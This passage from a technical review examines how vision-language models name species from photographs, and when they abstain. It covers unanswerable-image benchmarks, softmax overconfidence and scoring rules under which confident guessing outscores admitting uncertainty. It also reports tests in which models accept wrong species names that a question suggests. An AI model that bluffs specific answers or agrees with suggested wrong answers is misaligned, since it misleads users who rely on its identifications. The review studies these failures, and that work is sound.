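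The answerable set may have the more serious problem, because identifiers can agree on a species even when the photograph doesn't prove it. Someone who heard a fish crow call can upload a picture of it under that name, and a second user can agree because of the location. The picture then counts as answerable, although nobody could have named the bird from it alone. The paper describes no check for such cases and no quality filter for the answerable photographs, whereas every unanswerable photograph had to pass a quality filter.

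These errors can't explain the results by themselves, however. Suppose a share $c$ of the answerable set is really unanswerable and a share $d$ of the unanswerable set is really answerable. A model that recognised every photograph for what it was, and was equally confident within each kind, would score

$$100 - 50(c + d)$$

If a fifth of each set were misplaced, that model would still score 80. Its score would fall to 50 only if the misplaced shares of the two sets added up to 1, which would make the labels worthless.

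A cleaner test shows a model the same picture with and without the deciding feature. No one seems to have done this for species identification, but Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) did it for everyday objects in *MissingBench-Verified*. They erased one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from each of 452 real photographs. They then asked nine models from 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. On the original photographs, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time. On the edited ones, people answered "not visible" 98% of the time, but the models did so only 40% to 70% of the time. The rate was 46.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 54.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 70.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

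Each edited photograph has its own original, so a difference in familiarity can't produce this result. The task was easier in one way than identifying a bird, because the question named the missing part. But a bicycle without a handlebar is a stranger sight than a bird with its wing tips behind a leaf, and models may fill in a part more readily when the object can't work without it. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that nine commercial models still reported a lesion on 41% to 62% of images from which it had been erased, although some erasures may have left traces.

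Models do not necessarily become more careful as a comparison gets harder. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) found that models answered yes more often as pairs of animal images became easier to confuse.

### Changing the wording of the question

Lawrence and colleagues tested how often generative models write that the species can't be determined. They gave several open models the unanswerable photographs with three kinds of instruction. One just asked for the species, one mentioned that the photograph might be unanswerable, and one told the model to refuse if unsure. They worded each kind in 15 equivalent ways.

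When asked the plain question, the models rarely abstained. InternVL3's abstention rate also varied across equivalent wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which the researchers translate into a range of roughly 3% to 23%. The photographs were the same each time, so their content can't explain the variation.

Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average abstention rate from 15% to 67%, but it also doubled the spread between wordings, from 7 percentage points to 14. Mentioning that the question might be unanswerable from the photograph had no such effect. Gemma 3 abstained about 1% to 2% of the time whatever the instruction.

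The jump to 67% came from an experiment that used only unanswerable photographs, so Qwen2.5-VL might have refused two thirds of answerable ones as well. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested models on both answerable and unanswerable illustrated exam questions. They made some questions unanswerable by, for example, masking or blurring the picture or rewriting the question. By default, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of the unanswerable questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%. A strongly worded instruction that spelled out the consequences of a wrong answer raised these rates to 37.2% and 41.7%. The published totals imply that GPT-5 then also declined roughly one in ten of the answerable questions, and Claude fewer. The instruction therefore made both models somewhat more selective, but they still answered most of the unanswerable questions.

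The size of the effect can also depend on where the instruction goes. In Suresh, Dayal and colleagues' *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), telling a model to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 31 to 39 points for InternVL3-8B and by 30 to 45 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. InternVL3 refused more often when the instruction came before the question, and Qwen when it came after. An irrelevant instruction about harmful requests changed either model's rate by 6 points at most, so the increase came from the instruction's meaning and not just from the extra text. But many of the test questions were subjective, vague or based on a false premise. A model can often detect these flaws from the wording of the question, but not when every question is "What species is this?"

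### The reasons models give

Lawrence and colleagues' results for four generative models show little sign that the models abstained more often when a bird was blurred or obstructed than when identifying it required sound. A model that noticed visible problems would show that difference. The largest difference was in a model that abstained on 16% of the poor-quality photographs and 10% of those where sound was needed. The model that abstained most did so on 28% to 29% of the photographs, whatever the problem was.

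When the models abstained, the researchers checked which of the three reasons their answers mentioned. The models mostly cited poor image quality. When Qwen2.5-VL abstained, it gave the right reason for every poor-quality photograph, but for only 57.6% of those with a bad angle or an obstruction. For the other 42.4%, it cited poor quality. Almost no model ever mentioned sound, even when sound was the labelled reason.

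Some of these answers may be less wrong than the scoring suggests. A photograph of a flycatcher can be blurred and also show a species that only its song would identify, so a model that mentions the blur is accurate. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that models have had little experience of cases where sound decides the identification, because their training data focuses on images. The stated reason matters to users because a birder who is told that blur is the problem may go back for a sharper photograph when only a recording could identify the bird.

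## How a model arrives at a species name

Neither kind of model has a separate step that checks whether a photograph can support a species name. The example of a photographed eastern white pine, *Pinus strobus*, shows where each kind could stop before naming a species and why it usually doesn't.

### An encoder model always has a best match

In a test for *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, BioCLIP-2 had to match such a photograph with one of about 900,000 names from across the tree of life. It chose the white pine barkminer moth, an insect that feeds on the pictured tree. The researchers suggest that the moth's name lies close to pictures of pines in the model's vector space, which is plausible because the name contains "white pine". When they limited the list to the correct kingdom, BioCLIP-2's accuracy rose from 92.5% to 98.5% at phylum but hardly changed at lower ranks.

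The softmax formula explains how a poor match can get a high probability. Adding the same constant $c$ to every similarity changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{(s_i+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities. Suppose the pine photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 with three names, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The top name gets a probability of 88%. If a photograph of a teapot has similarities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 with the same names, its top name also gets 88%. The teapot's lower similarities were the evidence that no name on the list fitted it, and the softmax discards that evidence.

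A rule for answering "none of these" would have to use the similarities from before this step, for example by rejecting any image whose best match falls below a minimum. SigLIP's training avoids part of the problem because it scores each pair of image and text separately, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. But always taking SigLIP's best-scoring name still gives every image a name.

Another option is to add broader names to the list, so that the model can stop at the genus by choosing "a photo of a pine". This is not reliable, because the similarity score depends on how specific the caption is as well as whether it is true.

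### Specific captions score higher than broad ones

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, demonstrated this with everyday photographs and the encoder models of the time. They added 820 broader categories to the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard image collection, so that a leopard also counted as a feline and a mammal. They scored each image against a broad category in two ways, by its similarity to the broad name and by its highest similarity to any specific name within the category. Their measure, mean average precision, is high when photographs that belong to a category rank above those that don't.

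The smaller of two CLIP models scored 24.9 with broad names and 58.7 with specific ones, so CLIP was much better at finding felines when given "leopard", "lion" and "tiger" than when given "feline". The gap was even wider for larger models.

In another experiment, the researchers compared short, true captions such as "a photo of a dog" with detailed captions in which they had replaced one noun with the name of something absent from the picture. The false captions often had higher similarity scores. Very long, accurate descriptions scored lower than ordinary captions. Scores were highest for text about as detailed as the models' training captions.

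Training data is the likely cause. Moderately specific names are more common than broad ones in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. Categories with a larger difference in frequency tended to have larger accuracy gaps (correlation 0.43). A comparison of two models with the same architecture provides stronger evidence. The one trained on web captions scored 20.1 with broad names and 47.6 with specific ones, while the one trained on a version of ImageNet with many broad labels scored 38.2 and 41.2.

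A newer test suggests that encoders built for biology have a similar weakness. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) asked models to classify animals at six levels, with four possible answers at each. BioCLIP-2 chose the right species for 95.9% of the photographs but was right at all six levels for only 41.8%. So for more than half of the animals whose species it got right, it chose a wrong name at some higher level, even though the species determines all the higher levels.

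Adding "*Pinus*" or "Pinaceae" to the list is therefore not a safe way to let an encoder answer with a genus or family instead of a species. Summing the species probabilities within each genus avoids the unreliable broad names, but it still assumes that the right answer is on the list.

### A generative model completes the name

In a generative model, a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can process. If the language model then names the pine, and each half of the name is a single token, the probability of the whole name is

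$$P(\textit{Pinus strobus}) = P(\textit{Pinus}) \times P(\textit{strobus} \mid \textit{Pinus})$$

where both factors also depend on the photograph and the question. The second factor can be high even if the photograph contains no evidence of the species. *Ginkgo* has only one living species, *Ginkgo biloba*, so a model that writes "Ginkgo" on weak grounds will almost certainly write "biloba" next. For a pine, the model may write "strobus" because the name is common in its training text, whether or not the photograph shows the bundles of five needles that separate this species from the other native pines of eastern North America.

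The model could write "unknown" instead of naming a genus, or name the genus and then write "species uncertain". But it divides probability between these phrases and names, and captions, field guides and databases usually give a species after a genus. Tests that give no credit for abstaining may make the model more likely to give a name, even if its internal state contains a sign of doubt.

This explanation follows from how generative models produce text, but species benchmarks generally record only the final answer, not how much the photograph contributed to the second word of the name. A direct test would compare the probability of "strobus" after "Pinus" with and without the photograph.

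Invented names are the clearest sign that a model can complete a name without knowing the species. The 5.9% to 9.6% reported in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* came from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whose answers the researchers checked against GBIF's taxonomy. For the photographs at the upper end of that range, the breakdown was:

| Type of answer | Share |
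|---|---|
| A real species, but the wrong one | 90.0% |
| A real genus with an invalid second half | 6.3% |
| An invented genus | 3.3% |

These categories leave no room for correct answers, so they are probably shares of the wrong answers, and the rate among all responses would be lower. The paper, however, describes the overall figure as a share of all responses.

One would expect a model that completes names piece by piece to produce a real genus with an invalid second half. Some of these cases may have simpler explanations, such as a misspelling or a gap in GBIF's records. Gemma 3 4B invented names three to eight times as often as the Qwen3-VL models, and the larger Qwen3-VL models did so less often than the smaller ones. A database check can catch invented names but not wrong answers that name a real species, which were nine times as common.

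Small models sometimes fail to give a name, but not necessarily because they are uncertain. When the same researchers supplied a list of 96 species for camera-trap photographs, Qwen3-VL 2B gave no answer 48.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% to 3.0% for the 4B and 8B versions. Such a high rate in only the smallest model suggests that it had trouble following the instructions.

### Recognising a name and recalling it

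Bio-VQA, the benchmark from *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, shows how accuracy falls when a model has to produce names at finer ranks. It has 100,000 photographs, 10,000 from each of ten groups, including birds, insects, fishes, mosses and conifers. The researchers asked 18 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) about each photograph at every rank.

| Rank | Mean of 18 models | Best of the 18 | BioCLIP-2 | Most common answer every time |
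|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% | 91.1% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Class | 54.5% | 73.1% | 87.4% | 10.0% |
| Order | 54.1% | 75.7% | 82.1% | 11.1% |
| Family | 38.2% | 61.2% | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 44.4% | 69.1% | 3.5% |
| Scientific name | 12.3% | 26.9% | 54.4% | 0.1% |

The phylum scores overstate how well the models identify phyla, because half of the photographs show animals from Chordata, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. Three models did worse than a program that answered "Chordata" every time. But some class scores are a little too low, because the answer key no longer includes "Reptilia" as a class.

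BioCLIP-2's lead over the best generative model grows towards the species level. BioCLIP-2 is 1.2 times as accurate at class level and twice as accurate for scientific names. The comparison favours it because it was trained on the collection that supplied the photographs and chose from a fixed list. But it did much worse than most of the generative models on conifers and their relatives, averaging 18.2% across all ranks against 48.2% for Qwen3-VL-30B. The researchers suspect this is because the data covered the group poorly.

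Bio-VQA's prompts did not allow "unknown" as a correct answer, so an abstention would have scored zero. The instruction for scientific names began "Answer with ONLY the full binomial scientific name", and the software cut off replies after 15 tokens. Bio-VQA, like AgriTaxon, therefore can't show how often models would name a species if they could abstain.

Assuming that every correct species answer came with correct higher ranks, the averages imply that when a model got the scientific name wrong, it got the genus right 14% of the time, the family 30% and the order 48%. Shortening a wrong species name to its genus would therefore usually leave a wrong genus.

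For everyday names, the models averaged 3.9% when they had to supply the name themselves and 64.5% when they could choose from four options. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't retrieve it without a cue. That is partly right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference.

Guessing among four options gives 25%. If a model recognises a share $k$ of the organisms and guesses the rest, then

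$$0.25 + 0.75k = 0.645$$

and $k$ is about 53%. The wrong options also came mostly from the organism's wider class, so a model could often pick the right bird name by telling a duck from a warbler. This requires much less knowledge than telling one warbler from another.

The 3.9% probably understates recall, because the scoring required an exact match with the everyday name on record, so "eastern white pine" would be wrong if the key had "white pine". The same models gave the right scientific name for 12.3% of the same photographs. A fairer comparison is between roughly 12% and 53%, and easy options account for some of that gap. The models seem to recognise more names than they can recall, as the AgriTaxon results for pests also suggested, but Bio-VQA doesn't show that they can recognise half of these organisms to species.

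### Frequent and rare fish

Tests on fish show more clearly what happens when a model has rarely seen a name. *FishNet++* (Khan, Radwan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on photographs of 17,393 species. It classed species with at least three photographs in its collection as frequent, and those with one or two as rare. This is only a proxy for a model's familiarity with a species, because a fish that is rare in the collection may be common on the web.

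Generative models had to reply with only a scientific name, while encoder models had to match each photograph with written descriptions of 35,133 species. The researchers then looked up the genus and family of each species that a model named.

| Model | Species, frequent | Species, rare | Genus, frequent | Genus, rare | Family, frequent | Family, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 1.2% | 34.2% | 14.1% | 53.6% | 37.4% |
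| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.2% | 0.2% | 18.2% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 14.3% |
| SigLIP | 2.6% | 0.5% | 14.8% | 8.6% | 32.9% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o was about 15 times as likely to name a frequent species correctly as a rare one. Since it had to name a species for every rare fish, almost 99% of those names were wrong. Replacing each with its family name would have made 37% correct, so even the family was too specific for most of the rare fish.

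SigLIP was worse than Qwen2.5-VL at naming frequent species, but about twice as good at placing rare fish in the correct family. One possible reason is that SigLIP was given a description of every species, whereas Qwen2.5-VL had to recall a name.

Further tests on Qwen2.5-VL support this. When Khan and colleagues gave it the scientific names of fish and asked for their common names, or the reverse, it was right 3.6% of the time. On a standard set of 200 birds, it was right 40.0% of the time. The test used no photographs, so poor visual recognition can't explain the difference.

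The model could usually find the fish in a photograph, but it located the eye, mouth and tail much less precisely than a detection model trained on the same collection. It located these parts about equally well in frequent and rare species, with scores of 27.1 and 27.2 for the eye. This imprecision may lower accuracy on all fish, but it doesn't explain why accuracy falls so far for rare ones.

The researchers also showed Qwen2.5-VL images of fish and asked whether each fish belonged to a named species. When the wrong names were random species, the model accepted 81.4% of true names and 32.9% of wrong ones. When the wrong names were close matches, it accepted 56.4% of true names and 65.2% of wrong ones. The choice of wrong names shouldn't affect the rate for true names, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The high acceptance rate for close matches still suggests that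 asking a model to confirm its own answer would be a weak safeguard.

### Is the weakness in vision or in language?

Tan and colleagues argue that the language model is the bottleneck in open-source generative models. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B after the image encoder, after the projector and at the last layer of the language model. The classifiers recovered the taxonomy about equally well at each point, so the visual information was still present at the last layer.

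They then tested the language models on text-only versions of their questions. For animals, the language models from four open-source systems scored 11.6% to 54.2%, and GPT-4o scored 96.9%. Extra training on the picture questions also improved the open-source model's consistency more in text than with pictures.

These results show that the open-source models have trouble with taxonomy in text, and that their image vectors contain more information than their answers use. They don't establish that the language model causes the errors with photographs. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can pick out a distinction that the full model never learned to use. And knowing that *Pinus strobus* belongs to Pinaceae doesn't help a model recognise the species in a photograph.

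Two of Tan and colleagues' own results also show that missing knowledge is an incomplete explanation. When they put the full taxonomy of 200 birds in the prompt, the models improved little. The list should have helped more if missing taxonomy were the whole problem, although a small model may struggle to use such a long list. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on the text questions about animals but got every level right for only 43.0% of the animal photographs. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusion to open-source models because they could not examine GPT-4o's internal vectors.

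A model can also have taxonomic knowledge and fail to apply it. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with vision-language models built from them. The test described scenes and asked questions that depended on knowing, for example, that a dog is a mammal. Although the test used only text, the vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs.

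In most pairs, however, the two models did about equally well when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is a feline. The models' internal arrangement of such concepts had also barely changed. Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training improved the use of taxonomic knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Their evidence is correlational, and they tested everyday categories such as dogs and vegetables. A language model that classifies those correctly may still contain little information about fish or wasps.

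The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Tan and colleagues also found that the language models' internal vectors for biological names contain a good deal of taxonomic structure that the models don't express in their answers. A model can therefore score low on a taxonomy test either because it lacks the knowledge or because it didn't use it.

Bio-VQA offers another way to look at the question, because some of its models share a part. The benchmark's authors did not use them to settle this dispute, but the scores are informative:

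| Model | Language model | Image encoder | Genus | Scientific name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL's own | 42.0% | 26.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | InternViT-300M | 26.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-VL's own | 40.6% | 20.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | InternViT-300M | 19.1% | 7.7% |
| Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-8B | SigLIP 2 | 13.7% | 3.8% |

Three of the models started from Qwen3-8B, yet the best of them was five times as accurate on scientific names as the worst, so the original language model can't account for that difference. Nor can the choice of image encoder explain the gap between the two InternVL models, which have the same encoder. The one with the newer language model did worse.

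The developers also used different training data, which may matter more than either part. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, BioCLIP, with 300 million parameters, picked the right species from a list of 96 for 89.7% of clear photographs. The best generative model, with 8 billion parameters, did so for 56.5%. Khan and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on frequent fish from 6.2% to 37.0% by training it further on labelled fish photographs. Both results suggest that general training data has too few labelled organisms, but neither shows which part of a model this shortage affects most. Finding out would require replacing one part while keeping the training data the same.

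## Why tests and prompts encourage a guess

A model that can't tell which pine is in a photograph could write "*Pinus*, species uncertain", but many models name a species instead. One possible reason is that developers judge models by tests that reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The wording of a question can also discourage any reply except a name.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

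Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Abstaining always scores 0, while an answer with any chance of being right, even one in a thousand, has an expected score above 0, so abstaining is never the best choice.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale that may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details.

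Kalai and colleagues also note that bluffs tend to be specific. A student who is unsure of a date writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". In species identification, naming only the genus or family is like answering "autumn". The answer omits the doubtful detail and is probably true, but a test that accepts only species names marks it wrong.

The usual remedy is to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

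$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above 0 only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

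Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

### Choosing between species, genus and no answer

The same reasoning extends to taxonomic ranks. Suppose that a model has a blurred photograph of a wasp. It has a 0.4 chance of being right if it names the species and a 0.9 chance if it names only the genus. A correct species earns 1, a correct genus earns 0.5, and any error costs 1. The expected scores are:

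| Answer | Species accuracy alone | Half credit for genus, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 |
| Genus | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

If only species accuracy is scored, the model should name the species, even though it will be wrong more often than right. Under the other scoring rule, it should stop at the genus unless the species' chance of being right is above 0.675, three quarters of the chance for the genus.

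Half credit without a penalty would also favour the genus here, by 0.45 to 0.4. Partial credit encourages a model to stop at a higher rank, but without a penalty for wrong answers the model would never have a reason to leave the answer blank, however poor the photograph.

A fish identification test may show how scoring by accuracy penalizes a cautious model. In *VLM4Bio* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2024), models chose species names from lists for photographs of fishes, birds and butterflies. When all the options for a fish came from the same genus, GPT-4V was right 3.5% of the time and GPT-4o 5.5%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. LLaVA-1.5 7B, a much smaller model, scored 30.0%.

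Scores that far below chance suggest that the GPT models often didn't pick an option. Maruf and colleagues report that GPT-4V generally gave fewer wrong answers than other models but more often apologized and said it couldn't make out the organism. If that happened here, the test ranked two models that declined to answer below one that did little better than guess. Accuracy scores alone can't separate refusals from wrong choices, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

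### Is scoring really the cause?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether scoring models by accuracy would discourage a developer from making a model more careful. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

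| Model | Right answers, without and with safeguard | Wrong answers, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1.)

The safeguard removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. This is good evidence that scoring by accuracy penalises caution, but weaker evidence that it caused the models to guess. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they select training data and algorithms.

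Changing the reward during training is a more direct test. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a language model that had rarely abstained, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a harder science test, with a relative drop in accuracy of less than 15%.

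By the threshold rule, a model with this reward should abstain every time, since abstaining always earns full marks. The paper's explanation for why this doesn't happen is that a model can most easily raise its reward, with little change in behaviour, by keeping its confident answers and replacing the doubtful ones with abstentions. So the reward matters, but it doesn't fully determine what a model learns.

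Tests alone don't easily explain why models differ. The developers of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.1 both compete on public benchmarks, but in TerraIncognita, GPT-4.1 named species more readily than any other model, while Claude 3 Opus avoided naming them. None of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 review tests species identification, so the test-based explanation also depends on whether a habit of guessing on exam questions carries over to photographs of moths.

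Training on human preferences, which many developers do, also encourages guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The model learns to produce what they prefer, and better benchmarks wouldn't remove that incentive.

Some errors also arise before any test or rater is involved. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model trained to predict text will make errors on arbitrary facts at a rate at least close to the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem applies to facts with no pattern to learn, which is only partly true of species names. A moth's wings may reveal its genus, but the second half of its name can't be worked out from how they look.

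### How the wording of a question invites a name

Stating a penalty in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with text-only questions on twelve versions of four small open language models. With the threshold set at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

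With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, it lowered the rate by 5.5 points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct, so poor estimates of their own accuracy may not be the only problem.

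Larger models do better. The four models in the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose. They still answered too often when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, and all four scored lower than a program that always abstains.

Moon also found that asking for a brief reply lowered abstention from 20% to 9%. The effect was larger on a model that Moon had trained to abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, this model answered 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% when Moon added an instruction to keep the reply to a few words.

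This may matter for species tests, which often demand short answers. Bio-VQA instructs models to reply with only the full scientific name, so they can't give just a genus or explain their answer. A form with blank fields for genus and species implies that both have an answer, unless it offers "Unknown" as an option, as TerraIncognita's prompt did. Lawrence and colleagues' rewording experiment with birds shows that instructions can also change how often models abstain when they are given a photograph.

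A test's list of options can hide a model's caution as well as discourage it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that some tests discard any answer that isn't on the supplied list, so they could discard a correct genus. Other tests let the model answer freely and then match its words to the nearest name on the answer key, which can turn a cautious "some kind of pine" into a species the model never named.

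### Removing the right answer and suggesting a wrong one

Maruf and colleagues tested two of these influences, using 500 multiple-choice questions for each group of animals. In the None of the Above test, they replaced the correct species with "None of the Above", so this was always the right choice. In the False Confidence Test, they kept the correct species on the list but suggested a randomly chosen option to the model as the correct answer.

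| Model and animals | Right, ordinary question | Right, None of the Above test | Right, after suggestion | Agreed with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, fishes | 34.4% | 81.4% | 34.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4V, birds | 78.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4V, butterflies | 13.2% | 50.4% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o, fishes | 79.0% | 44.8% | 73.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, birds | 97.6% | 91.4% | 99.0% | 21.0% |
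| GPT-4o, butterflies | 56.4% | 4.6% | 53.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, fishes | 41.6% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, birds | 44.2% | 1.0% | 25.4% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, butterflies | 27.2% | 1.0% | 27.2% | 95.4% |

GPT-4o picked the correct butterfly species more than half the time when it was on the list, but rejected the whole list only 4.6% of the time when it wasn't. A good score on lists that include the correct answer can therefore be misleading. LLaVA almost never rejected the list for any group.

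GPT-4V's 81.4% on fishes may reflect a tendency to reject lists of fish names rather than good judgement. A program that always answered "None of the Above" would score 100% on this test, and GPT-4V recognised only about a third of the same fishes when the right name was available. To rule that out, the test would also need questions that offer "None of the Above" alongside the correct species.

The False Confidence Test has a clearer baseline. About a quarter of the random suggestions were correct, so a model that always accepted them would be right about 25% of the time. LLaVA did almost exactly that for fishes and birds, losing whatever ability it had shown on the ordinary questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at most about five points.

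GPT-4V agreed with only 4.4% of the suggestions about fishes, so it must have rejected most of the correct ones too. A low agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a model can tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Newer models have replaced all three, but in a later test by Khan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL also readily accepted wrong names for similar fish. A birder who asks "Is this a fish crow?" may therefore get a yes that depends more on the question than on the photograph.

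### When models answer too broadly

Some models have the opposite problem. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open generative models on images from ten collections, usually asking, "What type of object is in this image?" Only two of the collections, one of flowers and one of cats and dogs, consist of organisms.

Conti and colleagues scored the answers in several ways. One method counted an answer only if it contained the exact label, while another used a language model to judge whether the answer was compatible with the label. On the group of collections that included flowers, pets and food, Idefics2 gave the exact label for 3.0% of images, but the judge accepted 49.9% of its answers. Some of the accepted answers were probably synonyms, but the researchers describe Idefics2 as often correct but not specific enough.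 They call an answer such as "dog" for a pug correct but generic.

They then tried three changes to the prompt on the more finely divided collections and one of textures:

- Adding "Be generic" raised the share of correct but generic answers by 9.1 percentage points, but greatly reduced the share that were both correct and specific.
- Adding "Be specific" made every model worse, with more wrong answers of both the specific and the generic kind.
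- Naming the subject, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5% of the generic answers into specific ones.

The last result suggests that the models could produce some of the more specific names, but the first question didn't prompt them to. Similarly, a person who recognises watercress might say "a plant" when asked what type of object it is. The failure of "Be specific" suggests that asking for detail can lead a model to give a name it cannot support.

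These results don't show how often a broad answer was the wrong choice. Conti and colleagues judged whether an answer was generic by comparing it with the label, without checking whether the photograph could support that label. Their cutoff between generic and specific answers was also arbitrary. The cat and dog labels are breeds, which are finer than species, and the models are now old. The results still show that vision-language models don't always prefer the finest label.

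### A preference for fine labels, or a poor match to the evidence?

In the models that Conti and colleagues tested, the level of detail depended partly on the question. Asking about an "object" encouraged the answer "flower", while asking about the "type of flower" encouraged a more precise name. This is evidence against a fixed preference for fine labels, which should make a model name a breed or species however the question is worded.

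A more revealing test keeps the wording fixed and changes the evidence, as TerraIncognita did with familiar and unfamiliar insects. The change greatly affected how often o3 named a species, but may not have affected how often Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Models therefore differ in how well they match the rank they name to the evidence, as well as in how specific they are by default.

"A poor match to the evidence" describes the general problem better, because it covers answers that are too specific and those that are too broad. The scoring argument and the wording experiments help to explain why a particular model, given a particular prompt, leans towards one or the other.

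Suppose that half of a set of photographs show enough to identify the species and half show only enough to identify the genus. A model that always names the species is too specific on half of them. If an instruction makes it always stop at the genus, it is too vague on the other half, so it chooses the wrong rank just as often. The "Be generic" prompt seems to have had this kind of effect, since the models lost many answers that had been both correct and specific. Training methods such as SpeciaRL instead try to make the level of detail depend on what the model can get right.

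## Scoring answers given at different ranks

Suppose a photograph shows a moth, the snout (*Hypena proboscidalis*). One model answers "a moth of the family Erebidae" and another answers "a fungus". The first answer is true and the second is in the wrong kingdom, but exact-match scoring gives both zero because neither matches the answer key. Exact match therefore can't show whether a model stopped at a sensible rank.

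Strict scoring can mark a correct identification wrong because the model used an older name. In 2016, taxonomists renamed the green treefrog from *Hyla cinerea* to *Dryophytes cinereus*, but a model may still give the old name. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* therefore also reports a softer score that accepts older names listed by GBIF. Across the 18 generative models and two versions of BioCLIP-2, the softer score raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 65.8% at the class level, mostly by accepting "Reptilia". For scientific names, it raised accuracy only from 16.5% to 17.2%, so outdated names explain few of the wrong species answers.

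### Hierarchical precision and recall

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models*, give partial credit by comparing two paths through the classification. One path runs down to the model's answer and the other to the correct label. If $P$ is the set of groups on the answer's path and $T$ the set on the label's path, then

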